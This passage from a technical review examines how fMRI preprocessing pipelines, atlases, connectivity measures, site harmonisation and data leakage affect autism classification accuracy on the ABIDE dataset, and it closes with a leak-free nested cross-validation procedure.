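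Across the 192 combinations, accuracy in five-fold cross-validation ranged from close to chance to about 70 percent. Labelling all 871 people "control" would give 53.7 percent accuracy, so the gap between the worst and best combinations was roughly 16 points. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. At an accuracy of 62 percent, the standard error with 871 people is 1.6 points. If all the combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst would typically be about 9 points apart. Because the combinations share the same people and scans, their errors are not independent, which should make a chance gap smaller still.

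Burkhardt and Gießing offer the analysis as a demonstration of their software and do not interpret the results. The code, in Comet Toolbox's *Autism classification (resting-state fMRI)*, splits the sample the same way for every combination, so no combination is tested on an easier split. The code includes a warning that the results may overestimate the true effect, because the classifier has tens of thousands of measurements and relatively few people. Only 16 of the variants are for preprocessing (fewer in practice, because NIAK's "filtered" files contain unfiltered data). The other 12 come from the atlas, the connectivity measure and the classifier setting.

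Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, had earlier combined the same 16 preprocessing variants with six atlases and four connectivity measures, for 384 combinations. They also used logistic regression. Of their 882 participants, they used 176 to work out which combinations give similar results and 529 to compare accuracy, and set aside the other 177. Among the 529, the AUC averaged 0.65 (standard deviation 0.06) and ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. The average is much closer to the top of the range than the bottom, so probably most combinations performed about equally well and a minority did very badly.

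The study's table of best combinations lists scores from 0.471 to 0.756, which extend beyond that range because they come from different people. To find good combinations without testing all 384, Dafflon and colleagues wrote a search program that tried a few at random and used the results to choose the next ones. They ran the search 20 times on the 529 people and tested each winner on the 177 they had kept aside. With only 177 people in the test, the standard error of an AUC of 0.65 is about 0.04, so sampling error alone could account for scores between 0.57 and 0.73.

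The two lowest scores, 0.471 and 0.474, are too low for that. Both combinations used DPARSF data and measured connectivity by covariance, which is the correlation before division by the two signals' standard deviations. Covariance therefore depends on the units of the signal. DPARSF is the only one of the four pipelines that does not adjust the brightness of the images, so a scanner that produces larger numbers also produces larger covariances. Two near-matches in the table fit this explanation:

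- With the same atlas and optional steps, covariance scored 0.639 on C-PAC data and 0.471 on DPARSF data.
- With DPARSF data and another atlas, correlation scored 0.605 and covariance 0.474.

Dafflon and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, and two pairs are weak evidence for it. If it is right, though, skipping the brightness adjustment severely reduces accuracy with covariances but does no harm with correlations. Researchers then cannot look up a preprocessing step's effect on accuracy in advance, because it depends on the rest of the pipeline.

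The 20 searches selected 13 different combinations. Twelve selected C-PAC data, four CCS, four DPARSF and none NIAK. On the 177 people, the winners' scores averaged 0.65, the same as the average of all 384 combinations on the 529 people, so a combination that won a search did not necessarily do better on new people.

### The four pipelines side by side

Yang, Schrader and Zhang (2020) compared the pipelines more directly in *A Deep Neural Network Study of the ABIDE Repository*. They trained neural networks of four sizes on each pipeline's data from 1,035 people, using the CC400 atlas, which gave 77,028 correlations per person. The table gives the percentage of people labelled correctly in five-fold cross-validation.

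| Units in the network's two hidden layers | C-PAC | CCS | DPARSF | NIAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 and 64 | 75.27 | 71.11 | 66.38 | 68.79 |
| 256 and 128 | 74.40 | 70.53 | 70.53 | 68.50 |
| 512 and 256 | 75.27 | 71.11 | 66.67 | 67.92 |
| 1,024 and 512 | 74.78 | 70.72 | 66.76 | 68.02 |

In the second row, CCS and DPARSF have the same accuracy to two decimal places. The paper also gives them identical recall and precision, so someone probably copied the CCS line into the DPARSF table by mistake. The other three DPARSF results are all below 67 percent. Without the suspect figure, DPARSF drops from third place to last, behind NIAK, which the paper ranks lowest.

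Network size hardly affected accuracy, which varied by less than one percentage point within each pipeline, excluding the suspect figure. The best results for C-PAC and CCS, however, differed by 4.2 points, or 43 of the 1,035 people.

Whether 43 people is more than chance depends on a number that Yang and colleagues do not report. Both pipelines processed the same people, so the people who get the same label either way contribute nothing to the difference. Only those with different labels count, and since there are just two possible labels, exactly one pipeline is right about each of them. If neither pipeline were better, each of these people would be a coin toss. With D such people and a lead of 43, the test statistic is

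z = 43/√D

If C-PAC and CCS lead to different labels for 20 percent of the sample, D is 207 and z is 3.0. If they differ for 35 percent, D is 362 and z is 2.3. Both z values exceed the usual cutoff of 1.96. But because four pipelines make six pairs, a cautious analyst would raise the cutoff to about 2.6, which only the first value exceeds. The evidence for C-PAC's lead over CCS is therefore suggestive, and its strength depends on how often their labels agree.

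C-PAC's lead over DPARSF is harder to explain by chance. The lead is 88 people when the suspect row is excluded. Even if the two pipelines never led to an error on the same person, D would be about 600 and z would be 3.6. However, the copied line casts some doubt on the DPARSF figures, and no other study has found such a large gap between these two pipelines.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Built by Multiscale Atlases for Brain Disorder Diagnosis*, compared the DPARSF and CCS pipelines. Their classifier treats the brain as a network of regions and combines five atlases, which have from 100 to 500 regions. They selected 696 people with data from both pipelines and randomly split them five times, using 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Average accuracy was 69.4 percent with DPARSF and 70.6 percent with CCS, and the difference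 was not significant in either of two tests (p = 0.728 and p = 0.526).

Five splits are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two pipelines. If their results varied independently from split to split, the reported spreads imply a 95 percent interval for the difference from about 2 points in favour of DPARSF to 4.5 points in favour of CCS. The 4.4-point gap that Yang and colleagues reported between these pipelines falls just inside that interval, which should probably be wider because the five test groups overlap. So the two studies do not contradict each other, and Liu and colleagues have shown only that any difference for their classifier is unlikely to be very large.

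Jiménez-Valverde and colleagues added a fifth pipeline, from Duke University, and tried six classifiers on 1,110 scans with the AAL atlas. Their text gives a top accuracy of 70 percent, for a neural network on C-PAC data, but their table gives the same combination a sensitivity of 67 percent and a specificity of 66 percent. These figures conflict, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. The results for a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups, are more consistent. Its sensitivity and specificity average 67 percent for CCS, 66.5 percent for C-PAC and DPARSF, 63 percent for NIAK and 57 percent for Duke.

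The Duke result is not a clean comparison, because the researchers downloaded the data for the other four pipelines but ran Duke's themselves, with a different filter and a version of the atlas in slightly different coordinates. They also tuned each classifier separately for each pipeline. This is a reasonable way to find out how well each pipeline can do, but it means the classifier was not exactly the same for every pipeline. Among the downloaded pipelines, the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of pipeline. On CCS data, replacing the support vector machine with a single decision tree lowered the average from 67 to 57 percent.

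*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracies: 98.2 percent with DPARSF, 97.6 with C-PAC, 97.2 with CCS and 93.1 with NIAK. The researchers trained a neural network on data from all four pipelines, using 884 people and the AAL atlas. Before training the network, they reduced the 6,670 correlations per person to 1,000 by repeatedly training a classifier on the diagnoses and discarding the least useful correlations.

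The paper describes this selection before the division into five folds and does not mention repeating it within each fold. An earlier version, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), describes the steps in the same order. If the researchers selected the correlations once, using all 884 people, the selection used the diagnoses of the people in the test folds, and the accuracies are too high.

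Other results make this more likely. Vidya and colleagues note that earlier neural networks reached at most 66.8 percent when they used all the correlations directly. Discarding measurements adds no information about anyone, so a rise of 31 points needs an explanation. In *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data*, Abraham, Milham and colleagues (2016) fitted every step of their analysis using only the people in the training set, and found that accuracy fell when they kept only a tenth of the connections.

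If the selection used people in the test set, the ranking of the pipelines means little, because it partly reflects how easily the method could find chance patterns in each version of the data. The top three pipelines are also very close. DPARSF classified only about nine more of the 884 people correctly than CCS did.

Vidya and colleagues also examined which brain regions their network relied on. Parts of the visual cortex ranked highest with CCS, C-PAC and DPARSF, and they take this as evidence that the network had learned about autism rather than quirks of the dataset. The agreement makes it less likely that one pipeline created the pattern, but it can't rule out a quirk of the scans, because all three pipelines processed the same scans. For example, ABIDE's sites gave different instructions about keeping the eyes open, which could affect visual regions regardless of the pipeline.

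| Study | People | C-PAC | CCS | DPARSF | NIAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, best network, without the suspect row | 1,035 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| Jiménez-Valverde and colleagues, support vector machine | 1,110 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 696 | not tested | 70.6 | 69.4 | not tested |
| Vidya and colleagues | 884 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.2 | 93.1 |

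NIAK ranks last in two of the three studies that tested it and second to last in the other, and none of Dafflon and colleagues' searches selected it. This fits Fales and colleagues' finding that the brain's known networks barely stand out in data preprocessed with NIAK. The studies all draw on the same data collection, so they do not confirm the result independently, but it holds for several classifiers and atlases.

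The ranking of the other three pipelines varies from study to study. CCS comes first in two of the four studies, one of which did not test C-PAC, while C-PAC and DPARSF come first in one each. C-PAC may also have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its data. *MADE-for-ASD* lists 11 earlier classification studies that used C-PAC, one that used CCS and one that used DPARSF. Researchers tend to keep the network designs and settings that worked in earlier papers, and most of those papers will have tested them on C-PAC data.

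### Changing one step at a time

Filtering and global signal regression are easier to study than the choice of pipeline, because users of the shared release can switch each one on or off separately, while any two of the pipelines differ in several steps.

*Examining the Impact of fMRI Preprocessing Steps on Machine Learning-Based Classification* (2023) tested filtering and global signal regression on ABIDE's first collection. The study used a long short-term memory network, which reads the signals moment by moment instead of working from correlations, on segments of one, two or three minutes. Accuracy was significantly higher without filtering, while global signal regression made no significant difference.

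The result for filtering may be specific to this kind of classifier. Fales and colleagues found that filtering hardly changes average connectivity, so it might have little effect on a classifier that uses correlations. When a network takes the signal itself as input, filtering removes everything faster than 0.1 cycles per second from that input. The removed part may include brain activity, but it also contains traces of breathing, heartbeat and the scanner's timing, which differs between sites. Higher accuracy without the filter therefore does not prove that unfiltered data are better for detecting autism.

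Dafflon and colleagues' table contains one pair of combinations that differ only in filtering. With CCS data, the CC400 atlas, global signal regression and correlations, the score was 0.740 with the filter and 0.756 without. That difference is well within the sampling error for 177 people.

Abraham and colleagues predicted diagnosis with and without regressing out estimates of head motion and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their C-PAC data had already been through a 24-column motion regression, so they were comparing one round of motion regression with two.

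Their other test of motion is more informative. They summarised each person's head movements in 56 numbers, such as how irregular the movement was, and trained classifiers on those alone. Chance accuracy was 53.7 percent, and the best method reached 54.3 percent when the training and test groups came from the same sites and 52.8 percent at new sites. The recorded movements did not distinguish the autistic people in this sample of 871 from the others, so motion is unlikely to be the main reason why classifiers succeed on it. Human raters had already excluded scans with large movements, so the result may not apply to the 1,035 or 1,112 people in other studies.

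### The atlas and the connectivity measure

The multiverse studies blur a distinction that Fales and colleagues make between cleaning the data, which pipelines and filters do, and modelling it. The choice of atlas is a modelling choice that reflects assumptions about how the brain is organised, and so is the choice of connectivity measure. Two teams can therefore start from identically cleaned scans and still give their classifiers very different numbers.

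Abraham and colleagues studied these later choices using only C-PAC data. They compared three existing atlases with four methods that derive regions from the training scans. They also compared three connectivity measures and three classifiers. The choice of atlas affected accuracy most. The best was multi-subject dictionary learning, which finds compact regions that recur across people. It was significantly better than every alternative except the anatomical Harvard-Oxford atlas.

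The simplest of the three connectivity measures is the ordinary correlation between two regions. It can be high because both regions follow a third. Partial correlation removes this indirect link. If Σ is the matrix of covariances between all regions and P is its inverse, the partial correlation between regions i and j is

−Pᵢⱼ / √(Pᵢᵢ × Pⱼⱼ)

Suppose regions 1 and 2 each correlate at 0.6 with region 3 and have no other connection. Their ordinary correlation is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and their partial correlation is 0.

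The third measure, the tangent projection, describes how a person differs from the group. With Σₛ as the covariance matrix of person s and M as an average matrix for the training group, it is

Tₛ = log(M^(−1/2) × Σₛ × M^(−1/2))

Multiplying by M^(−1/2) on both sides removes what is typical of the group, and the matrix logarithm then puts increases and decreases in connectivity on a comparable scale. A person who matched the group average exactly would have a matrix of zeros after both steps.

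With only two regions of equal and constant variance, the tangent value for the pair is the person's correlation minus the group's, after both undergo the z conversion that Fales and colleagues used. If the person's correlation is 0.60 and the group's is 0.50, the tangent value is 0.69 − 0.55, or 0.14. With more regions, each value also depends on how the other regions relate to one another, so it no longer describes a single pair. Abraham and colleagues mention this as a drawback of the method.

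Partial correlation and the tangent projection both need a covariance matrix that a computer can safely invert, and short scans do not provide one. A scan with 77 images, like those from Oregon, cannot yield an invertible matrix for the 84 regions that Abraham and colleagues used. They dealt with this by shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix S with a simple one:

Σ = (1 − α)S + α × v × I

Here v is the average variance of the regions, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the method calculates from the data. A larger α makes the matrix more stable but pulls the covariances between regions towards zero.

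The tangent projection gave the highest accuracy in every setting, though only its advantage over ordinary correlation was statistically significant. Ordinary correlation beat partial correlation, perhaps because ABIDE's scans are too short to estimate partial correlations well. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* also recommends the tangent projection.

Dafflon and colleagues agree that the tangent projection performed well whatever the preprocessing, and found that the connectivity measure was the main factor determining which combinations gave similar results. Yet only three of their 20 searches ended at a combination that used the tangent projection. A quarter of the 384 combinations used it, so picking at random would have produced about five. They conclude that no single component is best for every purpose. The searches may also have missed better combinations, because they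 tested only a fraction of them.

Findings on the best number of brain regions also conflict. Abraham and colleagues got their best results with 40 to 100 regions, and performance became unstable above 140. Yang and colleagues chose an atlas with about 400 because it had done best in their earlier work, and the three highest scores in Dafflon and colleagues' table come from that atlas. The studies used different classifiers and connectivity measures, so the best number of regions may depend on both.

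Even when the preprocessing stays the same, the number of possible analyses grows quickly. Graña Romay and Silva (2021), in *Impact of Machine Learning Pipeline Choices in Autism Prediction*, considered six atlases, five connectivity measures, six ways of extracting or selecting features and nine classifiers. These options allow 6 × 5 × 6 × 9 = 1,620 combinations.

Abraham and colleagues also found that these choices mattered less as the sample grew, and that the size of the training group was the most important factor. Accuracy was still rising at the full sample size. Some of the sensitivity to processing may therefore result from small samples, in which a classifier cannot distinguish stable patterns from chance ones.

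Nobody seems to have measured the effects of the preprocessing pipeline and the atlas on autism classification on a common scale, as Fales and colleagues did for connectivity. Burkhardt and Gießing ran every combination, so their results would allow this comparison. Averaging the accuracies for each pipeline over all the other choices would isolate the pipeline's effect, and the same calculation would work for the atlas. For now, the best estimate comes from comparing separate studies. With a fixed atlas and classifier, C-PAC, CCS and DPARSF usually give accuracies within about 4 points of each other, except in Yang and colleagues' DPARSF results.

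### How many people would get a different label

Suppose two pipelines each lead to 70 percent accuracy. If they never lead to errors on the same person, their labels differ for 60 percent of people. If their errors are independent, the first label is right and the second wrong for 21 percent of people (0.7 × 0.3), and the reverse is true for another 21 percent, so the labels differ for 42 percent of the sample, or 435 of 1,035 people.

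In reality the errors will overlap, because both pipelines start from the same scan. If p is the accuracy of each and φ is the correlation between their errors, the share of people with different labels is

2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

| Correlation between errors | Share with different labels | People out of 1,035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42% | 435 |
| 0.25 | 31.5% | 326 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 217 |
| 0.75 | 10.5% | 109 |
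| 0.9 | 4.2% | 43 |

No published study of ABIDE seems to have counted the people whose classification changes with the pipeline. Kaveh and colleagues come closest. They consider 16 processed versions of each person's brain network, but they study uncertainty in the networks, not in the diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues' tables give a lower limit on how many people's labels changed with the pipeline. Their smallest network labeled 712 people correctly with NIAK data and 687 with DPARSF data, a difference of only 25. But the recall figures show that with NIAK, the network was right about roughly 30 fewer people in one diagnostic group and 55 more in the other. So at least 85 people, or 8 percent of the sample, received different labels. The true number is probably much higher, because this calculation misses every case where two changes within the same group cancel out.

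With little extra work, researchers could measure how often pipelines classify the same person differently. Cross-validation already predicts a label for every person under every pipeline, so they would only need to compare the labels. Burkhardt and Gießing's code saves only the accuracy of each fold and discards the labels, but a small change to it would give the disagreement between all 192 combinations.

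A count of the labels that change with the pipeline would need a baseline, because labels can also change when the same classifier is retrained on the same data. Neural networks start from random values, and dividing the data into different folds changes which people's scans are used to train the model that classifies each person. If retraining alone changed 12 percent of labels and switching pipelines changed 20 percent, the full 20 percent could not be attributed to the pipeline.

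Most of the changes would affect people whose scores are near the cutoff. If the scores from each pipeline follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.81, 20 percent of people get different labels. At a correlation of 0.95, which most researchers would call excellent agreement, 10 percent still do.

Knowing whether two pipelines agree can help a clinician judge how far to trust a label. In the example with independent errors, both pipelines are right for 49 percent of people and both are wrong for 9 percent, so when they agree, the shared label is correct 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for either pipeline alone. With an error correlation of 0.5, which is probably more realistic, the shared label is correct only 75 percent of the time, and 21 percent of people would get no clear answer because the pipelines disagree.

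## Testing a classifier without inflating its accuracy

With a fixed atlas and classifier, three of ABIDE's four shared pipelines usually give accuracies within about 4 percentage points of each other. A flawed test can easily inflate accuracy by more than that. Before trusting a difference between pipelines, readers need to know how the researchers divided people into training and test groups, and whether any information from the test group influenced the processing or the choice of results.

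### Three ways to split the people

A random split ignores where people were scanned. A site-balanced split gives the training and test groups the same mix of sites and diagnoses. The third option is to hold out whole sites for testing and train on the rest.

Random and site-balanced splits both estimate how well a classifier would do on new people from the same sites. Balancing makes the estimate steadier, but the classifier can still use the site as a clue, because each site has about the same share of controls in the training and test sets. Leaving out whole sites removes this clue and estimates how well the classifier would do at a new hospital, if that hospital resembles the study sites.

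Abraham and colleagues used both methods on 871 people. Average accuracy was 66.9 percent with site-balanced splits and 66.8 percent with whole sites left out, but the standard deviation across test groups rose from 2.7 to 5.4 points. Sensitivity at the left-out sites averaged 61 percent with a standard deviation of 17 points, so sensitivity at a new hospital could be far from the average. Site-balanced splits are therefore better for detecting small differences between pipelines, while leaving out whole sites is better for predicting performance elsewhere. Both accuracies come from the best of the many pipelines tried, so they are probably slightly too high.

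The definition of a site also matters. Mohammadpour, Shaeri and Middel (2026), in *PsyDrift*, left out each of 20 "sites" in turn, although only 17 institutions contributed to ABIDE's first collection. They counted two samples each from Leuven, Michigan and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as separate sites. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, merged each of these pairs because both samples' anatomical scans used the same settings. When Mohammadpour and colleagues left out one UCLA sample, the other stayed in the training data. The second UCLA and Michigan samples had the highest AUCs, 0.94 and 0.93, while the lowest was 0.68. Chance may explain part of this, but neither result comes from a test at a new institution.

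The average AUC over the 20 sites was 0.798, but when the researchers pooled everyone's scores from one of their five runs, it was 0.751. The site average compares autistic people only with controls from the same site, while the pooled AUC also compares people across sites, so it falls if scores run higher at some sites than at others. Such shifts can also make a cutoff chosen at one site unsuitable for another. In *ABFR-KAN* (2026), a classifier trained on scans from New York University had an AUC of 0.718 at Michigan but an accuracy of only 55 percent. It still ranked people fairly well, but the New York cutoff was probably too high or too low for Michigan, and a hospital would need patients with known diagnoses to reset it.

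A test on left-out sites can still be unsound. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* reports an average accuracy of 82.0 percent over 17 left-out sites, about 15 points above the result from Abraham and colleagues. Its classifier also used structural scans, but when Mohammadpour and colleagues added structural scans to their own, the AUC rose only from 0.750 to 0.752. To judge a result this high, readers need to know which steps the team fitted before it set the sites aside.

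### Comparing two pipelines on the same folds

A fair comparison gives both pipelines the same people and the same folds. Researchers can then subtract one accuracy from the other in each fold. They should not put those differences into an ordinary t-test, however. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of Parkinson's disease classifiers, cites work by Nadeau and Bengio showing that the ordinary test finds differences too easily, because the training sets overlap. Their corrected version is

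t = d / √[(1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²]

where d is the average difference, s its standard deviation across folds, J the number of test folds, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in each training and test group. The ordinary test leaves out n₂/n₁.

Suppose one pipeline is on average 2 percentage points more accurate than another over ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, and the standard deviation of the difference across the 50 folds is 4 points. The ordinary test gives t = 3.5, which looks like strong evidence. With n₂/n₁ = 1/4, the corrected test gives t = 0.96, which is not statistically significant. More repetitions would shrink 1/J, but they would add no new people and leave n₂/n₁ unchanged.

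The autism study *CFBrainAug* (2026) uses this corrected test on 50 shared folds and adjusts for the number of methods compared. Liu and colleagues compared DPARSF and CCS on five random splits. Applying the correction to their comparison widens the interval for the difference by half, so their data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 4 points for DPARSF to a lead of about 6 points for CCS.

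### Leaks that enter through processing

Data leakage occurs when information from people in the test set is used in training. Steps that process each person's scan separately, such as realignment, nuisance regression and filtering, cannot cause it, so researchers can safely run them before splitting the sample. The risk comes from steps that estimate values from the whole group's data.

| Step | What it learns from the group | Does it use the diagnoses? |
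| --- | --- | --- |
| Group template | Average brain shape | No |
| Atlas derived from the scans | Boundaries of the regions | No |
| Tangent projection | Average connectivity | No |
| Scaling | Average and spread of each measurement | No |
| Harmonisation | Each site's typical deviation | Sometimes |
| Feature selection | Which measurements separate the groups | Usually |

A ready-made atlas does not inflate accuracy if it was built from scans of people outside the study. Abraham and colleagues derived their best atlas from each set of training scans alone, which gave them ten slightly different versions. They had to combine these before they could describe the regions their classifier relied on.

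Steps that use the diagnoses, or whatever else the model predicts, are far more dangerous. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately created leaks while predicting age, reasoning scores and attention problems from functional connectivity. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. In one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people, selecting the best 5 percent of connections from everyone, instead of only from the training group, raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.83 for age, from 0.30 to 0.47 for reasoning, and from 0.01 to 0.48 for attention problems. The leak raised the correlation most for attention problems, which the scans barely predicted without it. It had less effect in a dataset of nearly 8,000 children, where chance patterns are weaker.

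The study did not include autism classification, but autism is also hard to predict from these scans, and most ABIDE studies have about 1,000 people or fewer. A team can easily cause the leak by accident, for example by looking for brain networks that differ between autistic people and controls in the whole sample and then building a classifier from those networks.

Including the same person more than once is another source of leakage. When Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20 percent of the participants, the correlation between predicted and actual scores for attention problems rose by 0.28. Pooling ABIDE's two collections carries this risk because 38 people have scans in both. If one scan is in the training group and the other in the test group, the classifier can do well by recognising the person.

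Some leaks lower the score, so they can make a good pipeline look worse than a bad one. In the same dataset, using data from all participants to remove the effects of traits such as age and sex reduced the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09.

### ComBat and the site problem

Harmonisation is meant to remove differences between sites. The most common method is ComBat, which geneticists first used to correct for differences between batches of samples. As Marzi and colleagues explain, it describes each measurement y as

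y = m(X) + γ + δe

Here m(X) is the value expected from the person's age, sex and other recorded traits X. The site's shift is γ, its scale is δ, and e is what remains of the individual variation. The harmonised value is

y* = (y − m(X) − γ)/δ + m(X)

Suppose the model predicts a cortical thickness of 2.60 mm for a person's age, and the site's measurements run 0.10 mm too high, with a spread 1.25 times what it should be. A measured thickness of 2.95 mm becomes (2.95 − 2.60 − 0.10)/1.25 + 2.60, or 2.80 mm.

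A small site has too few scans to estimate its shift γ and scale δ well for any single measurement. ComBat therefore combines information across measurements and moves each estimate towards the site's typical shift and scale. It still needs some scans from every site. If a team holds out a site for testing and harmonises its scans too, ComBat must estimate the shift and scale from the held-out scans. The measured accuracy then applies to a hospital that has already supplied a batch of scans.

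Some researchers include diagnosis among the traits in X. Rearranging the formula shows why this can leak:

y* = (y − γ)/δ + m(X) × (1 − 1/δ)

If the model associates autism with an extra 0.10 mm and the site's scale is 1.25, the label "autistic" adds 0.10 × (1 − 1/1.25), or 0.02 mm, to the harmonised thickness. Two people of the same age and sex with identical scans would get different values because of their labels. A classifier can combine these small differences across thousands of measurements. A hospital also could not apply the formula to a new patient without already knowing the diagnosis.

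Researchers include diagnosis in ComBat because, when one site scans mostly patients and another mostly controls, ComBat cannot otherwise tell the effect of the condition from that of the site, and may remove both. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, tested this with patients who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, using 100 patients and 10 controls from one site and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. The AUC was 0.81 without harmonisation, 0.84 with diagnosis in ComBat, and 0.64 with ComBat but without diagnosis. When each site had equal numbers of patients and controls, every method scored about 0.71, so harmonisation brought no benefit. Most of ABIDE's sites are much closer to the balanced case.

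Nieto and colleagues propose harmonising each test person's scan once under each possible diagnosis, then combining the resulting predictions with a second model. In the unbalanced test, this method also reached 0.84 without using the true label. But a high score in that test can come partly from recognising the site. On simulated data where the groups differed only through site effects, the method was still correct 52 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

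Serra, Mainas and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, tested harmonisation on samples of 473 to 688 males from both ABIDE collections. They estimated each site's shift and scale from controls only, and left diagnosis out of the model. To see how much of the site effect remained, they trained classifiers to tell which of two sites a control came from. The table gives the median AUCs for two of the samples.

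| Harmonisation | Structural measurements | Functional connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Fitted on all controls before splitting | 0.44 and 0.41 | 0.53 and 0.49 |
| Fitted on four-fifths of controls before splitting | 0.50 and 0.47 | 0.58 and 0.52 |
| Fitted only on controls in the training group | 0.67 and 0.63 | 0.68 and 0.66 |

Without harmonisation, the classifiers recognised sites almost perfectly, even though all scans of each type had gone through the same pipeline. Harmonising before splitting the data into training and test groups seemed to remove the site effect completely and gave the best AUCs for separating autistic people from controls. When the researchers avoided this leak by fitting ComBat only on the training group, some of the site effect remained, and autism classification was no better than without harmonisation. The four-fifths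 version used as many controls as the leak-free version but performed like the leaky one, so having fewer people to learn from does not explain the leak-free version's worse results.

The model did not include diagnosis, but fitting it only on controls uses diagnosis indirectly. Suppose a measurement has a variance of 1 at a site with n controls, and the software subtracts the controls' average from everyone's value. The variance around that average is 1 − 1/n for the controls used to calculate it and 1 + 1/n for everyone else, or 0.95 and 1.05 with 20 controls. On average, controls then lie slightly closer to the centre than autistic people on every measurement, even if autism has no effect on the brain. ComBat's pooling weakens this difference, but over 5,253 connections the difference could still help a classifier. In the leak-free version, the difference exists in the training group but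 not in the test group, so it may mislead the classifier and make the score slightly too low.

AUCs below 0.5 are another warning sign. If the software has given two sites the same average over the whole sample, a site that is slightly high in the training group must be slightly low in the test group, so the classifier tends to guess wrong. Marzi and colleagues found the same pattern when identifying sites from simulated cortical thickness data. There were ten sites, so chance accuracy was 10 percent. With 25 people per site, accuracy was 5.4 percent when they harmonised before splitting the data and 10.0 percent when they fitted ComBat inside the training folds. With 250 people per site, harmonising before splitting gave 8.5 percent. Many of ABIDE's sites have between 25 and 100 people, which is few enough for this leak to matter.

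Rosenblatt and colleagues, however, found that leaky site correction changed their correlations by at most 0.01. They did not fit the correction on controls alone, and they expect a large effect if patients and controls come from different sites. The effect of this leak therefore depends on the study design, but fitting ComBat inside the training folds is safe in either case. The choice of harmonisation also affects what researchers conclude about the brain. Serra and colleagues compared the 30 percent of connections that mattered most to the classifier with no harmonisation, leaky harmonisation and leak-free harmonisation, and found that only 50 to 64 percent of them were the same.

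### Choosing the winner by its test score

Even without leaks at any step, a team can inflate its accuracy by trying many pipelines and reporting only the best score. If a team tried 192 equally good pipelines, the number of combinations Burkhardt and Gießing ran, on 1,035 people with a true accuracy of 70 percent, each score would have a standard error of 1.4 points. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would average 2.73 standard errors above the mean, so the reported accuracy would be 3.8 points too high on average.

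Since all the pipelines process the same people, their errors are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

2.73 × 1.4 × √(1 − ρ)

or 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 points at 0.9. That is still enough to matter when the real differences between pipelines are only a few points. If some pipelines really are better, picking the winner is sensible, but its score is still likely to be too high. The cure is to test the winner on other people, as Dafflon and colleagues did.

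The inflation is worse in small samples. *Influence of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data Preprocessing Pipelines* compared seven pipelines for classifying schizophrenia in 72 people, and for each pipeline took the highest accuracy among 15 classifiers. At a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error with 72 people is 5.4 percentage points, and the best of 15 equally good classifiers with independent errors would appear about 9 points more accurate than it is. The inflation will also vary by chance from one pipeline to another, which makes their ranking less reliable.

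Reporting only the best random split also inflates accuracy. *Graph Attention Network-Based Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) tested an ABIDE classifier on 30 randomly drawn test groups. Accuracy averaged 88.8 percent, with a minimum of 79.6 percent and a maximum reported as 95.59 percent in one place and 96.59 percent in another. The minimum and the 96.59 figure would both fit a test group of 88 people. With groups of that size, sampling error alone would put the best of 30 results about 7 points above the average, which is close to the observed gap.

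Researchers can inflate a classifier's accuracy by choosing whom to exclude after seeing the results, and this is hard to spot because most exclusion rules sound reasonable. When Abraham and colleagues tested their classifier on sites left out of its training, they reported an accuracy of 66.8 percent for everyone, 68.7 percent without the smallest sites, 65.1 percent for right-handed males, and 69.7 percent for right-handed males aged 9 to 18. They published all four figures, but a team that published only the last could have justified the restriction as a way to make the sample more uniform.

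### A safe order of operations

Nested cross-validation prevents most of these problems by using one loop to make choices and another to score them. A final test set, which Rosenblatt and colleagues call a lockbox, adds a check on the researchers' own decisions. A safe analysis runs as follows:

1. Write down the exclusion rules, the candidate pipelines and the main measure of success.
2. Set aside the final test set, keeping all scans of the same person together. If the classifier is meant for new hospitals, set aside whole institutions.
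3. Run the steps that use one person's scan at a time, with every candidate pipeline.
4. Divide the remaining people into outer folds, and use the same folds for every pipeline.
5. Within each outer training group, make inner folds. Fit the atlas, harmonisation, scaling, feature selection and classifier on each inner training group, and use the inner test groups to choose the settings.
6. Refit everything on the whole outer training group with the chosen settings, and score the outer test group once.
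7. After all the decisions are final, repeat the selection on everyone outside the final test set, fit one classifier, and score the final test set once.

To compare pipelines, researchers run steps 5 and 6 separately for each. To estimate the accuracy of a "best pipeline", they include the choice of pipeline in the inner loop. They may then select different pipelines in different outer folds, and the score measures the whole selection procedure. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) follows much of this scheme on ABIDE. It holds out whole sites in five outer folds and groups the inner folds by site too.

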